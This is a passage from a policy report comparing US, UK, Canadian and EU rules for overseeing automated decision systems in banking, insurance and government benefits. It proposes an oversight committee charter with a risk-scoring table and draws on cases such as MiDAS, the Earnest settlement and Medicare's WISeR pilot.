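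The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* gives boards of directors no duties. It recommends clear policies, named people responsible for each stage of a model's life, an inventory of models and adequate documentation. It also says that banks should watch for conflicts of interest, such as those between model developers and validators, and that internal audit should judge whether these arrangements work without repeating the validation. *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, by the consultancy Patomak, lists the removal of explicit expectations for boards among the main changes. Patomak thinks banks with larger model risks may keep their boards involved and others may reduce board involvement.

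The guidance's closest equivalent to an oversight committee is "effective challenge", a term it keeps from 2011. This means critical analysis by people who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. A bank could give the job to a committee or to one senior person. The regulators add that good validation depends on rigour, not on how the bank organises its risk staff, which is a fair warning against committees that exist only on paper. But they do not say who decides when a model's owner rejects the challenge. A bank with an urgent business need can start using a model before validation is finished, if it considers limits on the model's use or closer monitoring.

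The Federal Reserve and the other agencies define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and their examples are losses, misstated accounts and poor decisions by the bank. If a data fault leads a bank to refuse 2,000 reliable borrowers, the interest it loses is a model risk. The harm to the borrowers is a matter for other laws, chiefly the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The guidance also leaves out systems that follow fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so a bank that built something like MiDAS to catch fraud could reasonably treat it as outside the guidance.

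A bank that ignores the guidance faces little direct consequence. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing it, says that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance "alone" will not. The difference may be small in practice, because a footnote to the shared text allows all three regulators to act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but a smaller bank should consider it if its models are unusually numerous or complex.

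The guidance covers AI except for generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which can take actions itself. It therefore covers a machine-learning model that estimates the chance of default, but not a language model that reads the applicant's documents and recommends a refusal. The regulators expect banks to rely on their own risk management for the excluded systems. In April the OCC said that the agencies would soon ask for comments on banks' use of AI.

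The OCC partly filled the gap in November 2026 with a framework for its examiners on what it calls "Super Intelligence", which covers credit decisions among other uses (OCC, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) that examiners may consider how serious and reversible a decision is, how much the system does without a person, and whether anyone can explain its output. The framework has a section on governance and accountability, but it creates no new requirements. Mayer Brown points out in *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that banks don't have to define how much AI risk they are willing to take separately from their other risks, which would normally be the board's job.

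State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September 2026 their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that state examiners may use when they inspect AI, as Pape reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). Banking guidance doesn't apply to lenders that aren't banks, but a state can impose oversight on them through a settlement, as Massachusetts did in 2025 with the student lender Earnest (see the next section).

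### Banks in Britain

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks. Its supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), took effect in May 2024. The PRA expects a bank's board to establish the framework for managing models, approve the policy, and decide how much model risk the bank will accept. That decision should include limits on how the bank uses models and thresholds for acceptable performance and errors.

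The PRA also expects the board to challenge the outputs of the bank's most important models and to understand their limits, the conditions in which they work, and what the bank will do if their performance gets worse. This requires more than reading a summary. The board should receive regular reports on model risk, including any significant change in performance, as well as an annual self-assessment and internal audit's findings. Buying a model from a supplier doesn't reduce the responsibility of the board and senior management.

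Besides the board, the PRA wants one named person to answer for the framework. That person must hold a "senior management function", a post whose holders the regulators approve individually, and the bank must write the responsibility into the official statement of their role. They should make sure that validation is independent, that the framework has enough staff, and that someone fixes problems promptly. Managers who own individual models stay responsible for them. Naming one person partly answers the objection, prompted by the Michigan case, that responsibility disappears when a group shares it.

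A supervisory statement has more force than the US guidance, because British supervisors expect banks to follow it and can raise failures with the senior manager personally. But it isn't a rule, and a bank doesn't break the law merely by departing from it. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026) clarified that a bank doesn't have to meet the statement's expectations to get permission to use internal models to calculate capital (the financial cushion a bank must hold), and that it has 12 months to meet them after first receiving permission.

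Only banks, building societies and some investment firms with that permission have to follow SS1/23, so it doesn't apply to insurers, credit unions or many smaller lenders. It covers all kinds of AI. It also goes further than the US guidance on fixed rules, since a bank should consider managing complex rules as it manages models if they have a large effect on business decisions. A British bank with a system like MiDAS would therefore have had to consider whether to validate it.

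The PRA, like the US regulators, is mainly concerned with the soundness of the bank. When it rates a model's importance, it considers how many customers are affected, but the harm it looks for is to the bank's finances, legal compliance and reputation. The FCA deals with harm to customers. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* explains that the FCA's October 2026 examples of good and poor practice added no rules. Firms remain responsible, however, for what happens to consumers when they use AI. Some firms had no formal process to test, challenge and approve new uses, and where firms set up governance only after deployment, staff had no clear way to raise problems.

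There is a reasonable case for the lighter US approach. Davis Polk notes that many people found the 2011 guidance too prescriptive but unclear in important places. Boards can also spend a lot of time approving policies that change nothing. But when the US regulators cut the paperwork, they also removed the duty for boards to set limits and hear when the bank exceeds them, which they could have kept in a short form.

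### Health insurers

States make most US insurance law. In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, which each state's regulator can issue in its own name. About two dozen states and the District of Columbia had done so by late 2025. Under the bulletin, an insurer should have a written programme for any AI that makes or supports decisions in its regulated business, including decisions about claims. Senior managers should run the programme and answer for it to the board or a board committee.

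The bulletin lets insurers choose their own structure but suggests they consider what amounts to an oversight committee, with members from the business units, actuarial work, data science, underwriting, claims, compliance and legal. The programme should cover validation, bias, changes in a model's accuracy over time, and models bought from suppliers. Its controls should be stricter where the possible harm to consumers is greater.

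The bulletin explains how regulators interpret laws that already bind insurers, chiefly those against unfair trade practices and unfair claims handling, and lists the documents a regulator may request. It creates no new law, so an insurer with no AI programme hasn't necessarily broken any. But if the insurer's model wrongly denies claims and the regulator investigates, the insurer will have to explain why it had no process for finding the problem.

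The bulletin has much less effect on Medicare Advantage, because federal law overrides most state rules on these plans apart from licensing and solvency. But a federal regulation in force since January 2024, 42 CFR 422.137, requires any Medicare Advantage insurer that uses prior authorization or similar controls to have a utilization management committee. ("Utilization management" is the insurers' term for deciding which care to cover and when.) The plan's medical director leads the committee. Its members must represent several clinical specialties, and most must be practising physicians. At least one physician must be independent of the insurer and free of conflicts of interest, and at least one must be an expert in the care of elderly or disabled people.

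A 2024 amendment added requirements for a member with expertise in health equity and for a yearly equity analysis. In November 2025, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) proposed removing these requirements, so an insurer shouldn't assume they still apply.

An insurer can't use a utilization management policy unless the committee has reviewed and approved it. Few of the other US rules discussed here give a committee a clear power to refuse. At least once a year, the committee must review every such policy against Medicare's coverage rules and current clinical guidelines, revise those that need it, and drop prior authorization for services that no longer warrant it. It must record the reasons for its decisions and give them to CMS on request.

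But that power covers policies, and the regulation doesn't mention algorithms. Suppose an insurer's approved policy is to cover a nursing facility for as long as the patient needs skilled care, and the insurer then buys software that predicts a discharge date. It could argue that the software only helps reviewers apply the policy and so doesn't need to go to the committee. But the regulation also covers procedures, and a tool that routinely affects when coverage ends is probably part of the procedure. Even then, the committee has no explicit duty to look at how often the tool is wrong, how many denials patients overturn on appeal, or where the insurer sets its threshold.

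The committee's independence is limited too. A committee of nine needs five practising physicians, only one of whom must be independent of the insurer. That physician can object and insist that the minutes record the objection, but she can't outvote the others. UnitedHealthcare's committee was already broadly similar when it tentatively approved the company's sorting model in 2021. The regulation would have changed who had to sit on it, but the committee might still have approved the model.

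In November 2024, CMS proposed requiring Medicare Advantage insurers that use AI or other automated systems to provide services equitably, whether a person or software was involved, and to follow existing law against discrimination. CMS left the proposal out of its final rule for 2026, issued in April 2025, and said only that it would keep considering the subject. Dropping the proposal mattered less to insurers and patients than some reactions suggested, because the proposal mostly restated duties that insurers already had. It would not have required any committee to validate a model, and insurers must still decide each case on the patient's own circumstances, whatever tool they use.

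### US federal agencies

Federal agencies have more detailed instructions. In April 2025 the White House budget office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), which replaced a memo from the previous administration. M-25-21 is mainly about adopting AI faster, but it also sets minimum safeguards. It requires each of the largest agencies to have an AI governance board, although an existing body can do the work.

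Like oversight committees, these boards consist of officials, but the officials are unusually senior. A deputy secretary or someone of equal rank chairs each board, and the agency's Chief AI Officer is vice-chair. The board must include the offices responsible for technology, security, data, budget, statistics, law, privacy and civil rights. But the memo gives it only a general task, to "coordinate and govern" the agency's use of AI. The memo doesn't require the board to approve particular systems or expressly authorize it to stop one.

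The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as a person's rights, health, or access to insurance, credit or government services. Having a person sign off on the decision does not exempt the system. The memo also lists uses that agencies must presume are high-impact, including deciding on benefits and loans, detecting fraud in government services, setting penalties in benefit programmes, and allocating care under public insurance.

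The presumption applies only when the output is a principal basis for a decision or action, so an agency might argue that it doesn't cover a score that only determines the order in which staff read claims. An official who decides that a listed use isn't high-impact must tell the Chief AI Officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of the reasons. The Chief AI Officer can reverse the decision at any time.

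Suppose a federal agency wants to use a model to recommend which disability claims to refuse. It must go through these steps before deployment:

1. It tests the model in a way that reflects real use, and plans how to reduce the risks. If it can't inspect a supplier's model, it can test the outputs instead.
2. It writes an impact assessment covering the purpose, the expected benefit, the quality of the data, the costs, and the possible effects on privacy and civil rights.
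3. Someone in the agency who took no part in developing the model reviews the assessment and identifies gaps or concerns.
4. The official responsible for accepting the risk receives the reviewer's comments and signs.

After that the agency must monitor the model, train the people who use it, provide human oversight, and collect feedback from users and the public. People affected by a decision must have access to a timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal. (The rules on human reviewers come later.)

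The signature matters because it records who made the decision. But the reviewer works for the same agency, and the official can sign despite the reviewer's objections. The Executive Office of the President also tells agencies to let trained officials accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level". So an agency can have a deputy secretary chairing its governance board while a programme manager several levels below decides to deploy the system. This lets people who know the programme make decisions quickly, but it may also leave the decision with somebody whose budget depends on the savings.

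The Chief AI Officer also has a conflict of interest, because her job is to promote AI in the agency and she can waive any of the minimum practices for a particular system. To grant a waiver, she must find in writing that the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. She can't delegate this power. She must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm every year that it is still justified, and the agency must publish a summary. Limited pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if she certifies them.

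Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document that they followed the practices, and the next section describes how they did. An agency must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply. OMB checks compliance through reports and inventories. The memo binds federal agencies as an instruction from the President's office, not a law passed by Congress, and a later administration can replace it, as this one did with the earlier memo.

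It wouldn't have helped anyone in Michigan, because it doesn't apply to state agencies and its definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. It also doesn't generally govern the tools that private Medicare Advantage insurers choose. It does cover AI that contractors use on an agency's behalf, which appears to include the six-state trial of AI-assisted reviews in traditional Medicare.

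### Canada's federal departments

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, first issued by the Treasury Board in 2019, would have treated a system like MiDAS differently. It covers any system that makes an administrative decision about a person or helps an official make one, whatever technique the system uses, and it expressly includes systems built on fixed rules. The directive applies to federal departments, so it would not cover a province's benefit office.

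Before using a system, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the system's design, data and likely effects. The score places the system at one of four levels, from Level I, for decisions with little or no impact and brief, reversible effects, to Level IV, for decisions with very high impact and permanent, irreversible effects. Higher levels carry stricter requirements for outside review, notice, explanation and human involvement.

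The required approval becomes more senior as a system's impact level rises. At Level III, the department's deputy head, its most senior official, must approve the system. At Level IV, the department needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of government ministers. These rules prevent a department from sending a high-impact system to a junior manager for signature, which M-25-21 seems to permit.

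Much depends on the score, which comes from a questionnaire the department answers itself. A department that wants to avoid the deputy head's scrutiny has some reason to describe the effects as short-lived. The directive makes this harder by requiring departments to publish the results, so outsiders can compare a low score with what the system does. A department could not easily describe the effects of a false fraud finding as short-lived if the finding took years to reverse. Departments must comply with the directive, but the government enforces it through internal management rather than fines.

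### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act will bind private companies as well as public bodies, though its main duties for high-risk systems don't yet apply. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the uses discussed here. The high-risk uses include AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare; AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness; and AI used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The Act doesn't separately name a private insurer's decision on whether to cover a particular treatment, so that use may fall outside the high-risk rules unless the insurer is acting for a public authority.

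Article 26 sets duties for "deployers", the organisations that use a high-risk system. They must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If they control the input data, they must ensure it is relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and tell the supplier and the authorities. They must keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people when it makes or helps to make a decision about them.

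Article 27 also requires some organisations to assess an AI system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. It applies to public bodies, private organisations providing public services, and companies using AI for credit scoring or for the insurance purposes on the list. The organisation must describe how and how often it will use the system, who could be affected, what harm they might suffer, and how people will oversee the system. It must also set out what it will do if the harm occurs, including its internal governance and its arrangements for complaints. It must then notify the national authority.

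Neither article requires a board or committee to do any of this. An organisation could give the whole task to a compliance officer and still comply. Boards still have a strong reason to take an interest, because breaching Article 26 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For banks, following the governance rules in EU financial law will count as meeting the monitoring duty.

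A system already on the market by December 2027 generally stays exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by a deadline in 2030. The Act's definition of AI isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so a European system like MiDAS could fall outside the Act.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Body required | What it must do | Binding force |
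|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware directors' duties (*Caremark*, *Stone*, *Marchand*) | Board; no particular committee | Make a good-faith effort to set up board-level reporting, and respond to warnings | Binding case law, but liability requires bad faith |
| US bank guidance (SR 26-2, OCC Bulletin 2026-13) | None | Banks should have clear roles, effective challenge, validation and an inventory | Not binding; regulators can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law |
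| UK bank principles (SS1/23) | Board and a named senior manager | Set limits, approve policy, receive reports, challenge the most important models | Supervisory expectation for banks with internal model approval |
| NAIC model bulletin | Senior management answering to the board or a board committee; oversight committees suggested | Run a written AI programme | Guidance in states that adopt it; the insurance laws behind it bind |
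| 42 CFR 422.137 | Utilization management committee | Approve policies before use and review them every year | Binding on Medicare Advantage insurers |
| OMB memo M-25-21 | AI governance board in the largest agencies | Coordinate AI use; separately, an independent reviewer comments and an official signs for the risk | Binding on federal agencies as an executive instruction |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | No standing committee; deputy head approves at Level III and Treasury Board at Level IV | Approve high-impact systems before use | Binding on federal departments |
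| EU AI Act, Article 26 | None; competent people must oversee the system | Monitor, keep logs, inform people, suspend use if there is a risk | Binding law; applies from December 2, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | None | Assess effects on fundamental rights before first use and notify the authority | Binding law; applies from December 2, 2027 |

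## Which systems the committee reviews, and what it can refuse

An oversight committee can refuse only the systems it knows about, so its work begins with an inventory. A good way to build one is for staff to collect every kind of notice the organization sends to refuse someone, delay or end a payment, or demand money back, then trace whether a model, a formula, a fixed rule or a person with a checklist produced it. Asking departments which AI they use works less well, because a manager who has relied on the same formula for fifteen years doesn't think of it as AI. Each entry needs an owner, the supplier if there is one, the threshold, the number of people affected in a year, and the dates of use. The dates matter when somebody complains about a refusal from two years ago and the software has changed since.

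### Sorting by consequence

A committee that meets once a month can't study everything on the list, so someone has to score each system. Five questions cover most of what matters:

| Question | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can a wrong result do to one person? | Minor inconvenience | A loss or delay most people could absorb | Loss of income, housing or care, or a penalty |
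| How easily can the organisation undo it? | Fully, within days | Within weeks, or with some lasting loss | After months, or never |
| How many people does the system affect in a year? | Under 100 | 100 to 10,000 | Over 10,000 |
| How far does the output determine the decision? | It only sets the order of work | It recommends an answer or flags a case | It decides, or staff rarely depart from it |
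| Does a denial save money? | No, or it costs the organisation money | Somewhat | Yes, and the organisation or its contractor keeps the saving |

A system needs full review if its total is 6 or more. It also needs full review, whatever its total, if a wrong result could cause someone to lose income, housing or care and the output does more than set the order of work. Without this second rule, a system that severely harmed 50 people a year could get a low score because it harmed so few. Every other system gets an owner, a short entry and a yearly check.

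MiDAS scores 10. Software that routes incoming post to the right team scores about 5, because it makes the routing decision for thousands of people, but a misrouted letter causes a delay of only a few days and saves nobody money. A fraud score for unemployment claims is harder to rate. The agency may argue that it only sets the order in which staff read files, and so claim 0 points for influence on the decision. The total still comes to 6, because a wrong flag can leave someone without income for weeks, late payment doesn't fully repair the damage, the system affects tens of thousands of people, and the agency saves some money.

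The question about savings is there because an organisation is slow to notice an error that helps its budget. M-25-21, the Executive Office of the President's memo to federal agencies, leaves savings out of its test for high-impact AI. Officials consider savings only later, in the cost section of the impact assessment, which the agency may already have decided it doesn't need.

The cut-offs are arbitrary. A committee should choose its own before it scores any live system, so that nobody can adjust them to suit a favourite project. It can check them against systems that have already gone wrong. The system's owner can propose a score, but someone outside the owner's department should confirm it.

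### The file and the decision

For a system that needs full review, the owner prepares a file that members can read in an evening. It should contain:

- what the system decides, and the written criteria it applies;
- where the data come from, and what happens when a record is missing or a person doesn't reply;
- the threshold, who chose it, and how many people a higher or lower one would refuse;
- the validation results, including any objections from the people who did the testing;
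- the letter a refused person will receive, and how she can appeal;
- the expected savings, and who keeps them;
- how staff would do the work if the system stopped tomorrow.

The committee then approves the system, approves it with limits, allows a pilot or refuses it. One limit might be to let software approve treatment requests but not hold them for extra review. A pilot should be small, with an end date and a question to answer. Under M-25-21, a federal pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and people should be able to opt out where possible. Without an end date, a pilot can easily become the normal way of working. Medicare's trial of AI-assisted reviews in six states, which many people call a pilot, will run for six years.

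The minutes should record the reasons, the votes, the conditions and the date the approval expires. Approvals should expire because, after launch, people have little reason to reopen a decision that seems to be working.

### Why simple rules and spreadsheets can qualify

Besides fixed rules, the US bank guidance excludes "simple arithmetic calculations, such as those found within spreadsheets", according to the OCC. This makes sense because the guidance addresses the particular ways statistical estimates go wrong, and a bank with thousands of spreadsheets can't validate each one as it would a credit model.

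People can still be wrongly refused a benefit by a system that only does arithmetic. Suppose a housing office pays a benefit to households that earn less than $2,200 a month, and a clerk's spreadsheet adds up the payslips dated in each calendar month. A woman who earns $500 a week has an average monthly income of $2,167, so she qualifies. But in months with five paydays, the spreadsheet shows $2,500 and the office stops her benefit. The spreadsheet adds correctly, but the way it selects payslips to add is wrong. It would score at least 7 in the test above, even if it affected only a few hundred households.

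M-25-21 also excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, even though it says no system is too simple to count as AI. An agency could therefore have to review a small statistical model but not a rule that ends benefits for far more people.

Including spreadsheets won't overload the committee if they are sorted first, because very few are used to decide whether a person gets money or care. The inventory can omit those used for tasks such as planning staff holidays.

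### How sorting failed in federal agencies

After the April 3, 2026, deadline for safeguards on high-impact AI, the government technology news outlet FedScoop asked 28 federal agencies what they had done and published the answers in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

Some agencies appear to have done the required compliance work. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. It also retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment, which exempted them. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short of the requirements. Its new inventory listed only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents. The State Department retired a pilot system, but its inventory listed no appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact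 uses.

A committee should read the inventory entries and not just the summary. For example, a NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact AI use had proper guardrails, but NASA's own inventory listed the independent review as unfinished and the monitoring plans as still in progress.

Other agencies removed the high-impact label from some systems. The Department of Energy removed it from two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant used at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency removed it from a records management system. Either change could be right. An office assistant that drafts emails probably shouldn't have been labeled high-impact, and correcting an over-cautious label leaves more time for serious cases. But the agencies made these changes around a deadline, when the label had just become more burdensome, and FedScoop's account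 includes no reasons for them.

Waivers were rare. FedScoop described only one, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The Department of Energy's Chief AI Officer had waived the independent review, although the department didn't need a waiver because it classed the tool as not high-impact. The waiver looks more like confusion over the form than an attempt to avoid scrutiny.

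The missing entries are more worrying. The Department of Health and Human Services, which runs Medicare, didn't answer and hadn't posted an updated inventory. Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce and Transportation hadn't posted one either. The Small Business Administration, which backs loans to small firms, had identified no high-impact uses. It may not use AI in those decisions, but readers can't tell from an empty list whether anyone searched properly.

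FedScoop's results depend heavily on what agencies chose to report, and a completed field doesn't prove that the safeguard works, but the results still suggest some precautions that take little effort. The committee should approve every downgrade itself, with the reason in writing, and report the downgrades to the board. It should also rescore a few low-rated systems each quarter. Appeals staff should choose which ones, since they hear from the people those systems affect.

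### Members and powers

The business owner has to attend because she knows how the system works and will have to carry out any conditions, but she shouldn't vote on her own proposal. The voting members need to include a clinician for coverage decisions or a credit specialist for loans, who can tell whether a refused person met the criteria. They also need to include a statistician to judge whether the tests support the claims in the file, a lawyer to compare the criteria and notices with the law, and someone from appeals who knows which mistakes keep coming back.

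One committee member should speak for the people who receive the decisions. A legal aid adviser, a patient advocate or a former claimant could do this, and the organisation should pay her for her time. She will often be the only member who has tried to answer one of the organisation's letters. Because the others can outvote her, she should have the right to send her objections to the board in her own words.

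No voting member should have a bonus, a budget or a performance rating that improves when denials rise. This is difficult in a small agency, where everyone's budget may depend on the same savings. It could borrow a committee chair from another department or from outside.

A veto means that a system can't go live or change its threshold without the committee's recorded approval. The technology team can enforce this by refusing to release software that has no approval number. Executives who disagree can take the matter to a board committee, which should decide in writing and attach the oversight committee's objection. This leaves the final decision with the board and keeps a record whenever the oversight committee is overruled.

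The power to refuse systems makes a committee too cautious over time, because members can expect blame for approving a bad system but seldom for refusing a good one, such as software that would approve urgent treatment in minutes instead of days. The committee should therefore have to give reasons for a refusal and meet a deadline, perhaps 30 days from receiving a complete file. The board should see how many proposals the committee has refused or changed. A count of zero after two years is a warning sign that the committee approves too readily, though managers may instead be withdrawing weak proposals before the meeting.

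The chair needs to meet the board committee regularly without the business owners present, and should report refusals, overrides and broken conditions as well as approvals.

### The Earnest settlement as a charter

In July 2025 Massachusetts settled with Earnest, a company that makes and refinances private student loans. Under the state Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and set up a form of oversight committee. It denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

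According to the state, Earnest already had written controls that didn't work. Its policies required a senior credit officer or a credit committee to approve any exception to a model's recommendation, but until 2018 underwriters could override the model themselves. Under another policy, the compliance officer was supposed to receive a certificate that each new lending criterion met the company's fair lending policy, but never received one. When staff denied an application manually, they had to choose the reason given in the denial letter from a menu that lacked some of the real reasons.

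The state also objected to two choices that a committee could have questioned in a single meeting. Until September 2017, the refinancing model scored applicants partly on the average loan default rate at their college, which the state said penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often. Until June 2023, a "knockout rule" automatically refused anyone without at least a green card, before considering whether they could repay. That rule was a single condition with no statistics, so it probably wouldn't count as a model under the bank guidance. The settlement requires Earnest to list and test its knockout rules as well as its models.

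The settlement works well as a first draft of a charter:

| Subject | What Earnest must do | What a fuller charter would add |
|---|---|---|
| People | Create an "algorithmic oversight team" with a chair who answers for its work | The roles above, and independence from sales and savings targets |
| Inventory | List all underwriting models at least once a year, with their data, parameters, dates of use and test results; list knockout rules with their thresholds | The number of people each rule refuses |
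| Testing | Test models and knockout rules for discrimination every year, and again after events such as an update or a credible staff complaint | Tests for wrongful denials of every kind |
| Concerns | Let anyone at the company report algorithmic bias to the team without reprisal, and respond | The same route for applicants |
| Overrides | Control and document underwriters' changes to scores and prices | Regular figures on how often they override, and in which direction |
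| Power to refuse | No stated veto | Approval before any launch or change of threshold |
| Reporting | Report to the Attorney General | Report to the board as well |

Most of the gaps exist because the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office was concerned with discrimination and misleading notices. A rule that turned away reliable borrowers of every background equally could pass all the required tests. The records are similarly limited because Earnest must keep the repayment history of the loans it makes but has none for the applicants it refuses.

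Earnest must report to the state, which gives the team an advantage that most committees lack. The company has 180 days to review its compliance, 90 more to correct what it finds and another 60 to report, so the state could wait 330 days for the first report. Three more annual reports follow. The state can go to court if it thinks Earnest isn't complying, but it must first give notice and meet with the company. Once the reports end, the team will depend on whatever standing Earnest has given it, and a way to reach the board would help it more than any other addition in the table.

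### Decisions made by contractors

An organisation that hires a contractor to make or recommend decisions still answers for them, so the contractor's system belongs in the inventory like any other. What the committee can learn about it depends on the contract. Before signing, the organisation should secure:

- the record of every case, including the score, the reviewer's decision and any appeal, with the right to keep it when the contract ends;
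- the right to test the software on cases that the contractor hasn't seen;
- advance notice of any change to the model or threshold;
- the right to audit refused cases and to suspend the system.

The Executive Office of the President also advises federal agencies to make sure that a supplier hasn't trained its model on the test data. A supplier may resist some of these terms to protect its trade secrets, but that is a weak reason to withhold case records, which reveal little about how the software works.

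Case records would also let an insurer compare its contractors. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) made such a comparison in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), which covered requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 Medicare Advantage insurers in June 2024. NaviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that used nH Predict, handled half of the requests and denied 14% of them. Insurers that processed requests themselves denied 11%, and other contractors denied 9%.

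The other contractors had the lowest denial rate, so these figures don't show that contractors in general deny more. The inspectors didn't compare decisions made with and without naviHealth's algorithm, so the figures don't show that software was the cause either. The inspectors had one month of data and recommended that CMS find out why the rates differ. Individual insurers' rates ranged from 0.4% to 23%, a much wider spread than between types of reviewer. For-profit insurers were also more likely to deny, according to Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care*. *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, from LeadingAge, an association of care providers, notes that naviHealth works for numerous insurers, so part of its higher rate may come from the insurers that hire it.

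The mix of patients could matter too. Insurers and their contractors denied 40% of requests for people who already lived in nursing homes and 11% of the rest. The overall rate was 12%, so residents made up about 3% of requests. If naviHealth denied each group at the same rates as everyone else, residents would have to make up about 10% of its requests to bring its overall rate to 14%. NaviHealth handled half of all requests, so its residents alone would be about 5% of the total, more than the estimated 3%. The published percentages are rounded, so this isn't conclusive, but a larger share of nursing home residents is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Other differences between patients could still account for some of the gap.

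naviHealth might have received weaker requests, so its higher denial rate doesn't prove that it made more wrongful denials. The appeal results, covered later, are more concerning. HHS OIG recommended that CMS regularly collect data on each request, including which contractor handled it, and CMS neither agreed nor disagreed. An insurer's committee can collect the same data now if the insurer's contract allows it.

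### Paying contractors from the savings

Medicare's six-state trial, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, began in January 2026. Six technology companies, one in each state, review requests for 13 kinds of service that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud. CMS has reason for concern, since Medicare spending on one of them, skin substitutes, grew by nearly 700% in two years, according to an earlier inspector general's warning cited in CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*.

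Doctors can ask for approval before treatment. If they don't, Medicare holds the claim until the company has reviewed it, according to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026). The companies earn money only when they refuse a request, though they also have to pay for reviewing the ones they approve. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the payment for a refusal starts from the average Medicare spending on that service in the region. CMS then applies a discount, the company's percentage share and an adjustment for the quality of its work.

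CMS has several safeguards against wrongful denials. A clinician must review every denial, and doctors can resubmit a denied request as often as they like at the reviewing company's expense. The company gets only one payment per patient for each service, so it doesn't earn more by denying the same patient repeatedly. It loses that payment if a later review or appeal reverses the denial. CMS also audits the companies, and its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says it may remove those with many inaccurate decisions.

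Some of these safeguards are weaker than they look. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained CMS records through a lawsuit. The records show that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5–10%. If a company's payment per refusal fell by 10%, say from $100 to $90, it could make up the difference by refusing about 11% more requests. Taking money back after an appeal does more to discourage bad refusals, but if a patient gives up after a refusal and never has the treatment, there is no claim to appeal, and the company keeps its payment unless an audit finds the mistake.

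In a research letter, Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country, before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% from January to June, and the other targeted services by 19.5%. According to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, they found no significant change in services outside the programme, so the programme probably caused the fall. The researchers couldn't tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some doctors may have stopped asking for approval, and some patients may still have been waiting.

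Delays were common. The target for answering a request was 72 hours, but one went unanswered for 83 days. Two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix, which covers Washington state, refused more than it approved. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* reports that CMS later ordered Virtix to produce a plan to correct its slow reviews. A high refusal rate might be reasonable for services chosen because of suspected abuse, but nobody can judge that without rereading the refused requests.

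A committee with the power to refuse could have delayed the Ohio launch until the whole process worked, including the parts that didn't involve AI. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. CMS kept to the date, and Innovaccer said it would approve every request until the software was ready. Approving by default was much safer than MiDAS's practice of treating a failure to respond as fraud. But doctors still needed a tracking number for each request, and some reported in March that they had waited more than six weeks for one.

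A flat fee for each review would remove the reward for refusing, but a company paid by volume gains from working too fast. The organisation would therefore need to check a random sample of approvals and refusals and reduce the fee if it finds errors in either. If an organisation insists on sharing the savings, the committee should at least require that sample to include patients who never appealed. CMS says its audits test whether decisions match Medicare's coverage criteria. According to Becker's *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*, members of Congress were still asking when CMS would share the findings of its first audit.

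## Testing the model before deployment

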